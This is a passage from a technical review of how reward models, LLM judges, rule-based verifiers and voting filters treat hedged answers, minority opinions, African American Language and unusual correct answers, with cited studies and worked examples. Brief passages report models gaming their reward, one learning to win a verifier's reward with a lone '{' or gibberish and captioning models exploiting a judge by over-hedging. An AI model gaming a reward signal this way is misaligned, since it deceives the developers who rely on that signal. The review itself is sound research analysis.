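| AllenAI Llama 8B | 5.6–62.6% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 26.7–38.9% | 9.4 | −3.6 |

The 22.6% average drop in accuracy that Fein and colleagues report is in percentage points. The preference for direct wrong answers over hedged ones appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where it chose the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time. DeBERTa, an older model, was close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones and had little accuracy to lose, so its small drop doesn't show that it treats hedged answers fairly.

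Reward models can penalise hedging severely. Skywork Llama 8B, then the top reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time on grade-school maths. The penalty hardly depended on whether the model ranked the answers correctly. It scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version 93–100% of the time on questions it ranked correctly, and 87–100% on those it got wrong.

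### Removing the uncertainty direction

A reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the score from those. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in this space that corresponds to hedging. They ran hedged and direct versions of the same answers through the model, averaged the final-layer activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a vector p. For any new answer with activations h, the correction is

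h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the activations point along the hedging direction. With α = 1, the formula removes that component completely, and the reward model scores what is left without being retrained.

The correction reduced the average accuracy drop from 22.6 points to about zero. It also partly restored the dependence on knowledge that an ideal filter needs. After the correction, Skywork Llama 8B preferred the direct version 59–74% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 23–51% of the time on those it ranked incorrectly. General accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by less than one point for four of the models and fell by 2.2 points for DeBERTa.

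The effect carried over to ordinary answers. In 257 cases on RewardBench 2, the corrected and uncorrected models preferred different answers. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. The corrected models' choices averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the uncorrected models' choices.

Full removal can discard useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether reward models favoured high confidence on the questions they got right. Removing the directions for those labels raised the rank correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B from 0.18 to 0.39 but cut it for Skywork Llama 8B from 0.35 to 0.13. In the Llama model, the directions evidently carried information about correctness as well as bias. Removing them at half strength left its correlation at 0.35.

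These findings all concern scores. Fein and colleagues ran best-of-n selection with a similar correction for length but not with the uncertainty correction, so it is unknown how many hedged answers the uncertainty correction would save from removal in a real pool.

### Where the bias came from, and LLM judges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had already tested the DeBERTa model in 2024, giving it questions about capital cities with replies worded in 30 different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The lower score for confident wording suggests that the model rewarded plainness more than certainty.

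They then looked at the preference data behind the model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. If we treat the raters' choices as a filter that keeps one of every two texts, the hedged share falls from about 4.7% to 4.5%. This change is small compared with a gap of nearly six points in reward. It is also only a correlation, since the rejected texts may have been worse in other ways.

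LLM judges showed a similar pattern in EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). In its question-answering half, the judge only has to check whether an answer matches a reference. Adding a hedge to GPT-4's correct answers still lowered Llama 3 8B's rate of accepting them from 95.0% to 47.8%, and GPT-4o's from 92.7% to 73.7%. Llama 3 70B's rate fell by only 3 points, and GPT-4-turbo's rose by 2. But when GPT-4-turbo had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, hedging the correct one lowered its accuracy from 92.9% to 86.3%.

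Human judges given the same question-answering task scored 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This may be consistent with the preference data, since people checking an answer against a reference have less reason to care about tone than people choosing the text they prefer. But a developer who replaces human checkers with a judge model can introduce a penalty on hedging that the people didn't apply.

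A hedge can also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, answers from a stronger GPT model beat those from a weaker one 58.6% of the time. After EMBER added hedges to the stronger model's answers, those answers won only 22.8% of the time.

Newer judges do better, though the tests differ. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) started with pairs of real responses that people had ranked, and used a model to rewrite each pair so that the worse response sounded more assertive and the better one less so. After the rewrite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 5.9% of its correct verdicts, o4-mini 10.3% and DeepSeek-R1 11.6%. Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging, reversed 68.4%. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's strongest judges may well be more robust.

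Three of the reward models in this test also appear in the table above. All three had accuracy drops of more than 22 points with short answers, but in this test the AllenAI model reversed 20.7% of its correct verdicts, while Skywork Llama 8B reversed only 6.3% and Skywork Qwen 8B 7.0%. The two Skywork figures are probably low because full responses differ in many ways that can outweigh tone, whereas in a one-line answer the hedge makes up half the text and a single word or number separates right from wrong. The newer test was also less demanding, because making a response less assertive doesn't always mean adding a hedge, and because Zhou, Huang and colleagues discarded rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking no longer matched the human one. That step removes pairs whose quality changed, but it can also remove those where the change of tone had the most influence.

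Graders can treat hedged answers unfairly even when the answers are long. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded job interviews with identical technical content. The model credited at least basic understanding to 7 of 11 candidates who spoke confidently and 2 of 11 who hedged. The sample is small, but the candidates hedged throughout the interview instead of only in an opening phrase.

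### When filters reward doubt

Filters can also favor vague answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared specific answers with vaguer rewrites, such as one stating that exercise "supports health" without explaining how. Both reward models and LLM judges chose the vague version more often than people did, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Vagueness differs from hedging because a vague answer needn't admit doubt. A filter could therefore discard "I'm not sure, but probably 1912" and keep an answer that avoids giving a date.

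Models can also use explicit hedging to earn reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, includes a penalty to discourage them from exploiting the judge by hedging throughout a caption. Each caption can include some uncertain phrases without penalty, and longer captions can include more. Every phrase beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. The penalty applies whether or not the image is unclear, so it could also lower the reward for warranted hedges in a caption of a blurred photograph.

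An LLM judge can instead be told to consider whether doubt is appropriate. Under the honesty rubric in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for generating preference data, the judge checks whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. Correct, confident answers fall in the same band as answers that make minor errors but identify precisely where they may be wrong. The judge must still know what is correct, which is hardest on the questions where hedges matter most.

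### What survives in a real pool

Zeng and colleagues started from a pool of about 300,000 instruction–response pairs and compared several ways of choosing a subset for fine-tuning. Their quality selector ranked examples by a score for features such as clarity and completeness. Their loss selector chose examples that the current model predicted poorly. They divided each trait's share of the selected data by its share of the pool, so a ratio above 1 means that selection made the trait more common.

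| Selector | Hedging | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.09 | 1.68 |
| Loss | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| Diversity of topic | 1.05 | 1.07 |

If 10% of the pool contained hedges, quality selection would raise the share to 10.9% and loss selection to 11.8%. These changes are small, and hedging had some of the study's least reliable automatic labels. Still, the results give no sign that quality selection filters out hedged answers.

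The large increase in long answers may explain this. Careful answers tend to be longer, cover more cases and express more doubt, so a filter that favors thoroughness can keep hedged answers even though it penalizes the hedges. Suppose a pool of 1,000 answers has the composition below, and a hedge lowers an answer's chance of being kept by 10 percentage points at either length.

| Kind of answer | In the pool | Pass rate | Kept |
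|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged | 150 | 50% | 75 |
| Long, direct | 150 | 60% | 90 |
| Short, hedged | 70 | 10% | 7 |
| Short, direct | 630 | 20% | 126 |

Hedged answers rise from 22% of the pool to 27.5% of the kept data (82 of 298). Without the filter's penalty on hedging, they would have reached 32.5%. A test on matched pairs would therefore correctly show a bias against hedges, even though their share increases after filtering.

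Being longer won't always help a hedged answer pass a filter. On maths problems, Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models had overcorrected for length bias. The AllenAI model picked the correct answer over a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% when it was wordy. With such a filter, a long, hedged solution is at a disadvantage for both its length and its hedging. On the broader RewardBench 2, however, the same model's rewards still rose with length, so the direction of the length bias depends on the task as well as the filter.

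Another reason not to apply the ratios from Zeng and colleagues to best-of-n is that their selectors chose whole examples from different prompts. A selector that favoured medical questions, for example, would also pick up the hedges in their answers. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, often from the same model and similar in length and content. If several are correct, even a slight bias against hedges can decide which one is kept. The risk is greatest for short factual answers, where the hedge is the main difference between candidates.

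There is less evidence about trained models, and it is less direct. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that base and instruction-tuned models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the versions trained by RL on human feedback did the reverse. This is consistent with a reward model that penalises doubt, but the RL versions also differed from the others in other ways. A direct test would be to sample many answers per prompt, select from the same pool with an ordinary reward model and with a corrected one, and train a separate model on each selection.

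## Do filters remove minority views and dialects?

In this literature, "minority" can refer to a minority view (an opinion that few people hold), a minority dialect (a variety of a language that few annotators write), or a contested answer (one to which evaluators give different scores). These don't always coincide. Evaluators can all reject an unpopular opinion, and they can disagree about a long but accurate answer that has nothing to do with anyone's politics or background.

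Reward models match some groups' opinions better than others', and many score dialects differently, though not always lower. It is less certain that filters therefore remove minority answers from training data, because the studies mostly test scores and don't count those answers before and after filtering.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven open reward models score every answer choice for questions from opinion surveys. A softmax turned the scores for each question into a distribution, in which a choice with score r gets a share proportional to e^r. Yang then compared this distribution with respondents' answers, overall and in 60 demographic groups, using an alignment score that runs from 0 (as far apart as possible) to 1 (identical). The main dataset, OpinionQA, has 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. A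 second, PRISM, contains people's conversations with language models and details of the participants' backgrounds.

How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. Alignment with all PRISM respondents ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia 7B. But the models tended to match the same groups best and worst. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups by alignment was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizenship.

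The best-matched people came from the American South and had less formal education. People earning under $30,000 were also matched well, so the models didn't simply favour the most advantaged. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political ideologies were matched poorly. Part of this pattern may come from the method. When a reward model gives the choices similar scores, it produces a nearly even spread over them, which is closer to the answers of a divided group than to those of a group that mostly agrees.

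Alignment on this measure also doesn't predict what a filter will remove. In the earlier 60–40 example, a reward model that reproduced the readers' split would have a perfect alignment of 1, but best-of-8 would remove nearly all the minority answers. Multiplying all the scores by ten would change the alignment but not which answer best-of-8 keeps. To predict a filter's effect, a researcher would need to know how often the reward model's top choice differs from each group's.

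Telling a reward model whose preferences to apply did not reliably correct the bias in Yang's tests. Yang tried three kinds of prompt: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question with the group's answer filled in. The effect sizes were between 0.06 and 0.15, and most reward models matched the target groups better without the prompt. On a test of stereotypes, the prompts made two of the five models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, and LLM judges, which follow instructions, may respond better.

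An alternative is to train a separate reward model for the minority. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this with a filter that works in the opposite direction from most. It takes preference pairs labelled by a minority group, discards those where a global reward model already agrees with the label, and trains on the third to a half that remain. But more data from the minority may not be enough. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that models designed to predict individual annotators' judgments do better on annotators who agree with everyone else. The number of training examples from an annotator had no significant positive association with accuracy, though this evidence is correlational.

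### The same text in two dialects

Dialect is easier to test than opinion because a researcher can write the same text in two dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with what they call White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAL. Some rules changed the grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and others changed the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

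All 17 reward models were worse at choosing the better answer in African American Language (AAL) than in mainstream English. Accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer that gave a PIN higher in AAL. Errors like this harm AAL speakers even if no dialect disappears from the data, because the filter selects worse answers to their prompts.

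Mire and colleagues also tested whether the models score AAL lower in general, and the result depended on who wrote the text. On the translated answers, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, with effect sizes (differences in average score divided by their spread) from 0.44 to 1.03. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no clear difference.

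The translations may explain some of this contrast. AAL-speaking students judged that the pronunciation rules preserved meaning well, but rated the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may therefore have penalised odd text as well as dialect. The human-written pairs have a different weakness, because most came from social media and had no prompts, so the models had to score them as replies to an empty message.

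A third test gives the clearest sign that a filter could remove AAL. When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models scored a mainstream reply above an AAL one, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. Best-of-n would therefore tend to keep the mainstream reply, although this test used only translated text. Users may not always object to losing AAL replies. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

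### Why an inconsistent bias is harder to correct

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each problem appeared in standard American English and in AAL with the same correct answer, so only the dialect of the question changed. For eight of the ten models, the average score gap between the two versions differed significantly from zero, but which version scored higher depended on the task.

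| Task | Average gap (positive favours standard English) | Gap after adding 0.06 to every AAL score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | +0.37 |
| Maths | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.02 |
| Logic | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| Planning | −0.14 | −0.20 |

A developer can't correct the AAL penalty by adding the same amount to every score, because the gap differs by task, as the last column shows. If the four tasks are equally common, the average gap is about 0.06, so an audit that pooled them would find almost no bias. Adding 0.06 to every AAL score would leave most of the penalty on algorithm problems and widen the advantage AAL texts already have on logic and planning.

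A developer would therefore have to estimate a correction for each task, know each prompt's task, and repeat the work whenever the reward model changed. In one family of reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, the average gap was +0.41 for the version built on a base model and −0.19 for the version built on an instruction-tuned one. A list of dialect words wouldn't help either, because when Yang scored tokens on their own, those found only in dialect texts scored higher than those found only in standard English. The fix that Fein and colleagues used for hedging, removing one direction from a reward model's activations, would probably also leave some of the bias, since the effect of dialect on the activations must vary with the task.

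The effects are small, at no more than a quarter of a standard deviation for any task. They would also matter less for best-of-n than for other filters, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. If the prompt's dialect shifts every score equally, best-of-n still picks the same answer. But a fixed threshold, or a ranking across prompts, would discard more of the algorithm questions written in AAL.

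### Gates that require agreement

Many pipelines use several evaluators and discard examples on which they disagree. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning preference pairs, including four that rely on votes by six reward models. A reward model votes against a pair if it scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. Two of the four methods act only if all six models vote against the pair (VoteAll), and the other two act if more than half do (VoteMaj). Under each rule, one method discards the pair and the other reverses its label. Other pipelines are much stricter and discard an example if a single evaluator objects.

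The table shows how often each rule would discard a pair if the six votes were independent.

| Chance that each evaluator objects | Discard if all six object | Discard if at least four object | Discard if any objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.01% | 1.7% | 74% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 34% | 98% |
| 80% | 26% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Labels that reflect a minority's preference and plain mistakes would both be in the bottom row, because the votes don't distinguish them. Contested pairs are in the middle row, where the choice of rule matters most. Real reward models often learn from similar data and make similar errors, so their votes are not independent. If all six models always voted together, every rule would discard 80% of the pairs in the bottom row, so requiring unanimous objections would give a minority no extra protection.

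In Yeh and Li's tests, discarding pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward of any method on all four datasets, as scored by a reward model that took no part in the voting. On one safety dataset, the reward rose from 6.32 to 8.48. Reversing the labels instead of discarding the pairs did worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets, and so did discarding only the pairs that all six models rejected. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs flagged by majority vote in one dataset and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data.

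These gains don't show that minority preferences survived the cleaning. Yeh and Li note that preference data have no ground truth, so they couldn't measure how many sound labels were removed. They acknowledge that cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. If the reward model used to evaluate the results favors what the majority prefers, its scores wouldn't reveal that loss.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter gate called DMAPO, which selects answers instead of pairs. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of another model, Qwen3-8B, each scored every answer from 1 to 10, one on helpfulness, one on factuality and one on conciseness. A fourth copy deducted up to 0.15 points for flaws. The gate kept an answer as a good example if all three scores were at least 7, and as a bad example if all three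 were at most 4. In both cases, the variance of the scores also had to be below 2.5. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 answers (3.45%) passed, 951 as good examples and 920 as bad ones.

This gate measures disagreement between criteria, not between people. An answer that scores 9 for helpfulness, 9 for factuality and 5 for conciseness fails, so careful answers with many caveats may be discarded. A cultural bias in Qwen3-8B could affect all three scores in the same way and never appear as disagreement. If all three copies gave an unpopular view a low score, the gate would keep it as a bad example, and training would then make the model less likely to express that view than if the gate had discarded it.

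### Why topic clusters don't measure dissent

Yao and colleagues checked whether such a strict gate had narrowed the data. They divided the pool into 200 semantic clusters and found that the kept answers covered 184 of them, compared with 187 for a random subset of the same size. The kept answers also scored only slightly lower than the random subset on two measures of variety in wording.

However, clusters of this kind mostly group texts by topic. An argument for rent control and an argument against it use much the same vocabulary, so they would probably fall in the same cluster. A cluster also counts as covered if only one of its answers remains. The average cluster held 271 answers before filtering, and the covered ones held about 10 afterwards, so the gate could have removed every dissenting answer without changing the number of covered clusters. To find out whether it did, a researcher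 would have to label each answer's stance and compare each stance's share of the answers to each prompt before and after filtering.

Developers would not see the loss of minority views and dialects in benchmark scores either. When Yao and colleagues changed the evaluator or its instructions, the new selections shared 71–85% of their examples with the original one, but the trained models' scores on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of conversational ability, stayed within 0.05 points of the original 7.50.

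### One score for divided preferences

A reward model that fits its training data perfectly may still serve a minority badly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) consider annotators from several groups. Group u makes up a share η_u of the annotators and prefers answer A to answer B with probability p_u. A single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons converges on the weighted average, Σ η_u p_u, and so loses the groups' separate preferences.

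They prove that the distance between this shared reward and the one that would suit group u is at least ε(1 − η_u)/4D, where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D limits the size of the reward model's features. The guaranteed mismatch is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups. A second theorem shows that the trained language model must also fall short of the best model for that group, by an amount that grows in the same way. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but it doesn't prove that a minority's preferred answers disappear.

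In an experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, the majority preferred positive reviews and cared little about length, while the minority preferred short reviews and didn't care about sentiment. The trained model wrote very positive reviews that didn't reflect the minority's preference for brevity, even though a review can easily be both positive and short.

Averaging annotators' preferences can leave the minority's preference with little influence. Suppose 80% of annotators always choose the more positive review and 20% always choose the shorter one, and each group picks at random when its own criterion doesn't separate the two. Between reviews of equal length, the more positive one wins 90% of comparisons. Between equally positive reviews, the shorter one wins 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to reward gaps of ln 9 (2.2) for sentiment and ln 1.5 (0.41) for brevity.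 Sentiment therefore counts more than five times as much as brevity, so best-of-n selects mainly on sentiment, and brevity decides only between reviews that are about equally positive.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward for each group and training the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting rewards to individuals, noting that the losses add up for someone whose tastes are in the minority on formality, detail and style at once.

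### When disagreement is noise

Some disagreement is only error, but the argument for separate rewards assumes that people disagree because they want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM in which the same annotator rated the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. Differences in values between groups can't explain these cases, though the search looked only for large gaps and so doesn't show how common they are.

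Removing errors can help a good deal. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) generated pairs of AI agent transcripts in which one agent was told to perform better than the other, then discarded any pair that either of two LLM judges rejected. In a sample of 150 pairs, the intended ranking matched the majority of three human annotators 73% of the time. Among the 104 pairs that both judges accepted, it matched 85% of the time. DMAPO found a similar benefit for Mistral-7B, which scored 7.50 on MT-Bench after training on answers that passed its filter and 7.10 after training on a random set of the same size. But Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly lower after training on the filtered answers than it had before.

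Chang and colleagues' test used the human majority as its standard, so discarding pairs on which a minority had good reason to differ would also have raised the agreement rate. Filters also make mistakes by that standard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a check on filtering with two older reward models, in which people agreed with about 70% of the labels the models upheld but only about 60% of those they reversed.

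Forcing annotators to pick one winner can also make an answer look rejected when most of them accept it. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt, and they could accept as many answers as they liked. In one example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or to 1963, for the formation of Malaysia. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard at least one answer that most annotators accepted. The answers in the third position won only 14 prompts but had majority support in 73.

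The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study still shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which can't be seen in data that records only the winning answer.

A vote count alone doesn't distinguish dissent from error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies labels for hateful and offensive posts, concedes that a 2–1 split could mean that one annotator misread the post. Asking the same annotators again would help, because careless answers should change while real disagreements persist. Real disagreements should also recur on related questions and among people with similar backgrounds.

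These checks require records of who gave each label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping and releasing these records, and reports that major developers have almost stopped describing their annotators since 2022. Annotators' backgrounds matter even when the annotators agree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because its annotators, a small group of PhD students, couldn't reach a consensus. A wider group might also have disagreed about some samples that the students all labelled the same way.

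## Do filters remove unusual but correct answers?

Unusual but correct answers can be missing from the training data for several reasons. A verifier may reject a correct answer because it is written in an unexpected form. A reward model or LLM judge may score it below an equally good answer that reads more like ordinary text. A filter that treats the most common answer as correct will discard a correct answer that is less common. The model may also write such answers so rarely that none appears in the candidate pool, in which case a better filter would not help.

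### Correct answers that verifiers reject

Rule-based verifiers almost never accept a wrong answer to a maths problem, but they reject a fair number of right ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this for three widely used verifiers, using answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table shows the share of correct answers that each verifier rejected.

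| Verifier | Four maths datasets, average | Hardest of the four | Physics, finance and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 14% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 8% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 7% | 12% | 53% |

The VERL verifier mostly compares strings, while the other two can parse mathematical notation. In one case the reference answer was an angle of π/4 and the model answered 45°, the same angle, but the rules marked it wrong.

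The Hugging Face verifier also rejected a larger share of correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only the stronger models solve, with answers that the verifier's rules handle badly. If they are right, a developer who upgrades the generating model but keeps the old verifier will lose more correct answers than before.

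*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure of 38.5%, but this is the share of rejections that were mistaken, rather than the share of correct answers that were rejected. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote four answers to each of about 250,000 maths problems. A rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format, and two LLMs agreed that 87,000 of these were correct. At most about 770,000 of the million answers can have passed, so the checker must have rejected at least about 10% of the correct answers, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found for maths.

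The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. For one problem, the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model wrote "odd". Differences in notation were another cause, as when the model wrote k < −5 and the reference gave the interval (−∞, −5). Xu and colleagues also count 85.71 as correct where the reference is 600/7, which a strict examiner might refuse, so the rate depends on how much rounding is allowed.

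Many of these rejections do little harm to the training data. If another candidate gives the same answer in the expected form, the filter keeps that one, and the data loses only a different way of writing the answer. The loss is more serious if the filter rejects every correct candidate. Extra samples may not prevent this, because the filter compares them all with the same awkwardly worded reference. Early in an RL run on difficult questions, Prime Verifier found no correct answer among eight attempts for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% for the LLM annotators. Filtering the same attempts for fine-tuning would have removed roughly 15% of the prompts through verifier error alone.

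A second check can recover many of these answers. TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that re-examines only answers that the rules reject. When Xu and colleagues added it to RL training of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, accuracy on a benchmark of hard-to-check answers rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Accuracy on three standard maths benchmarks changed by about one point or less in either direction. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the training answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to rejection sampling but didn't test this.

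Model-based verifiers can make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one to recognize more correct answers, then used it as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the model being trained had learned to earn the reward with a single "{" or a long run of gibberish. A different verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, didn't have this problem. The risk is probably smaller in a single round of filtered fine-tuning, because the candidates come from a model that hasn't trained against the verifier and would seldom produce such answers.

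### Familiar text as a tie-breaker

Many prompts have no single right answer for a verifier to check, so a reward model or judge has to choose among several good ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters tend to favour the most conventional of them, and that reward models learn this preference. They call it *typicality bias* and write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

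r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's actual usefulness, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. The middle term uses π_ref(y | x), the probability that a base model gives the answer, as a stand-in for familiarity. If α is positive, the more familiar of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether a base model's average log-probability per token predicted which answer people rated as more helpful. It did, with an α of 0.57 under one large base model and 0.65 under another. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as great.

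But correctness is only part of usefulness. Typical text may also be clearer or better organised, and the pairs weren't matched on those qualities, so some of the measured α may reflect a reasonable preference for better writing.

The formula for KL-regularised RL, given earlier, shows what this reward would do to a model. Substituting it in gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

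The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so the filter just raises the base model's probabilities for them to a power greater than one. This shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. Suppose α equals β, so the power is 2, and the base model writes one of two equally useful answers 90% of the time and the other 10%. The odds rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the rarer answer falls to 1.2%.

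The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in this formula, because they apply to the average log-probability *per token* and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers 100 tokens long, the equivalent weight on the total would be a hundredth as large. The odds ratios are safer to use. At β = 1, training would multiply the odds in favour of an answer one standard deviation more typical by about 1.42. At β = 0.1, it would multiply them by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33.

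Best-of-n can remove even more unusual answers, because it keeps the top-scoring answer however small its lead. If the scorer always rates the familiar answer slightly higher in the 90–10 example, best-of-8 keeps the unusual one only when all eight samples are unusual, which happens once in 100 million prompts. Real answers differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so the loss would be less extreme.

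LLM judges also seem to prefer predictable text. Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 chose the better answer. The preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This comparison didn't control for correctness, so better answers may simply have been more probable. It also measured probability with five open base models, not with GPT-4. A judge could prefer predictable text in general without especially favoring text it would be likely to write itself, and distinguishing the two would require the judge's own probabilities.

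Training a model on the surviving answers doesn't necessarily make its answers less varied than they are. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys and measured how often two answers to the same question matched. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did, but with enough data all four models came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models' solutions were initially more varied than the accepted human solutions and others' were less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

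Humans wrote these answers, and no filter had selected them for familiarity. The result suggests that SFT can preserve unusual answers if the dataset contains enough of them.

### When most of the candidates are wrong

A developer without reference answers can use agreement among the model's own answers instead. The model solves each problem many times, the filter treats the most common final answer as correct, and training uses the solutions that reach it. This works well when the model's mistakes lead to many different answers. A correct answer that appears in 30% of attempts wins the vote if no wrong answer appears in more than 10%.

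Majority voting fails when the model tends to make the same mistake. Suppose it gets a question right 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%. The right answer wins the vote 27% of the time with nine attempts, but only about 2% of the time with 101, so more sampling makes the result worse. This also does more harm than an over-strict verifier, which leaves correct answers out of the data. When the wrong answer wins the vote, the filter discards every correct solution and keeps the wrong ones as training examples.

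A vote on final answers can remove a correct solution when most other attempts make the same tempting mistake. It doesn't penalise an unusual method that reaches the usual answer.

A learned scorer can also favour a method that usually works over the one that works in the case at hand. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, illustrate this with decimal comparisons. Reading digits from left to right is enough to see that 3.9 is greater than 3.11, but comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0 requires doing the sums first. A scorer that has learned how often each method succeeds will rate left-to-right reading higher, because most questions of this type are simple.

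Bu and colleagues prove that best-of-n with such a scorer fails on the harder question with probability approaching one as n grows. With more candidates, it is more likely that at least one uses the popular method, and the scorer then picks that candidate. The proof assumes that the scorer averages over all questions of a type, so a judge that worked through the particular sum could do better.

Filters that measure closeness to a reference can have a similar effect without a vote. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulates a mixture of one large group and one small one, repeatedly keeping the data closest to a verifier's reference. When the selected data replaced the old data each round, the small group vanished with samples of 100 or 300 and nearly vanished with 500.

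### Reasoning too rare to survive

Suppose a model finds an unusual proof in one attempt out of 200. If a developer samples 16 attempts, there is a 92% chance that none of them contains the proof. The developer would need about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

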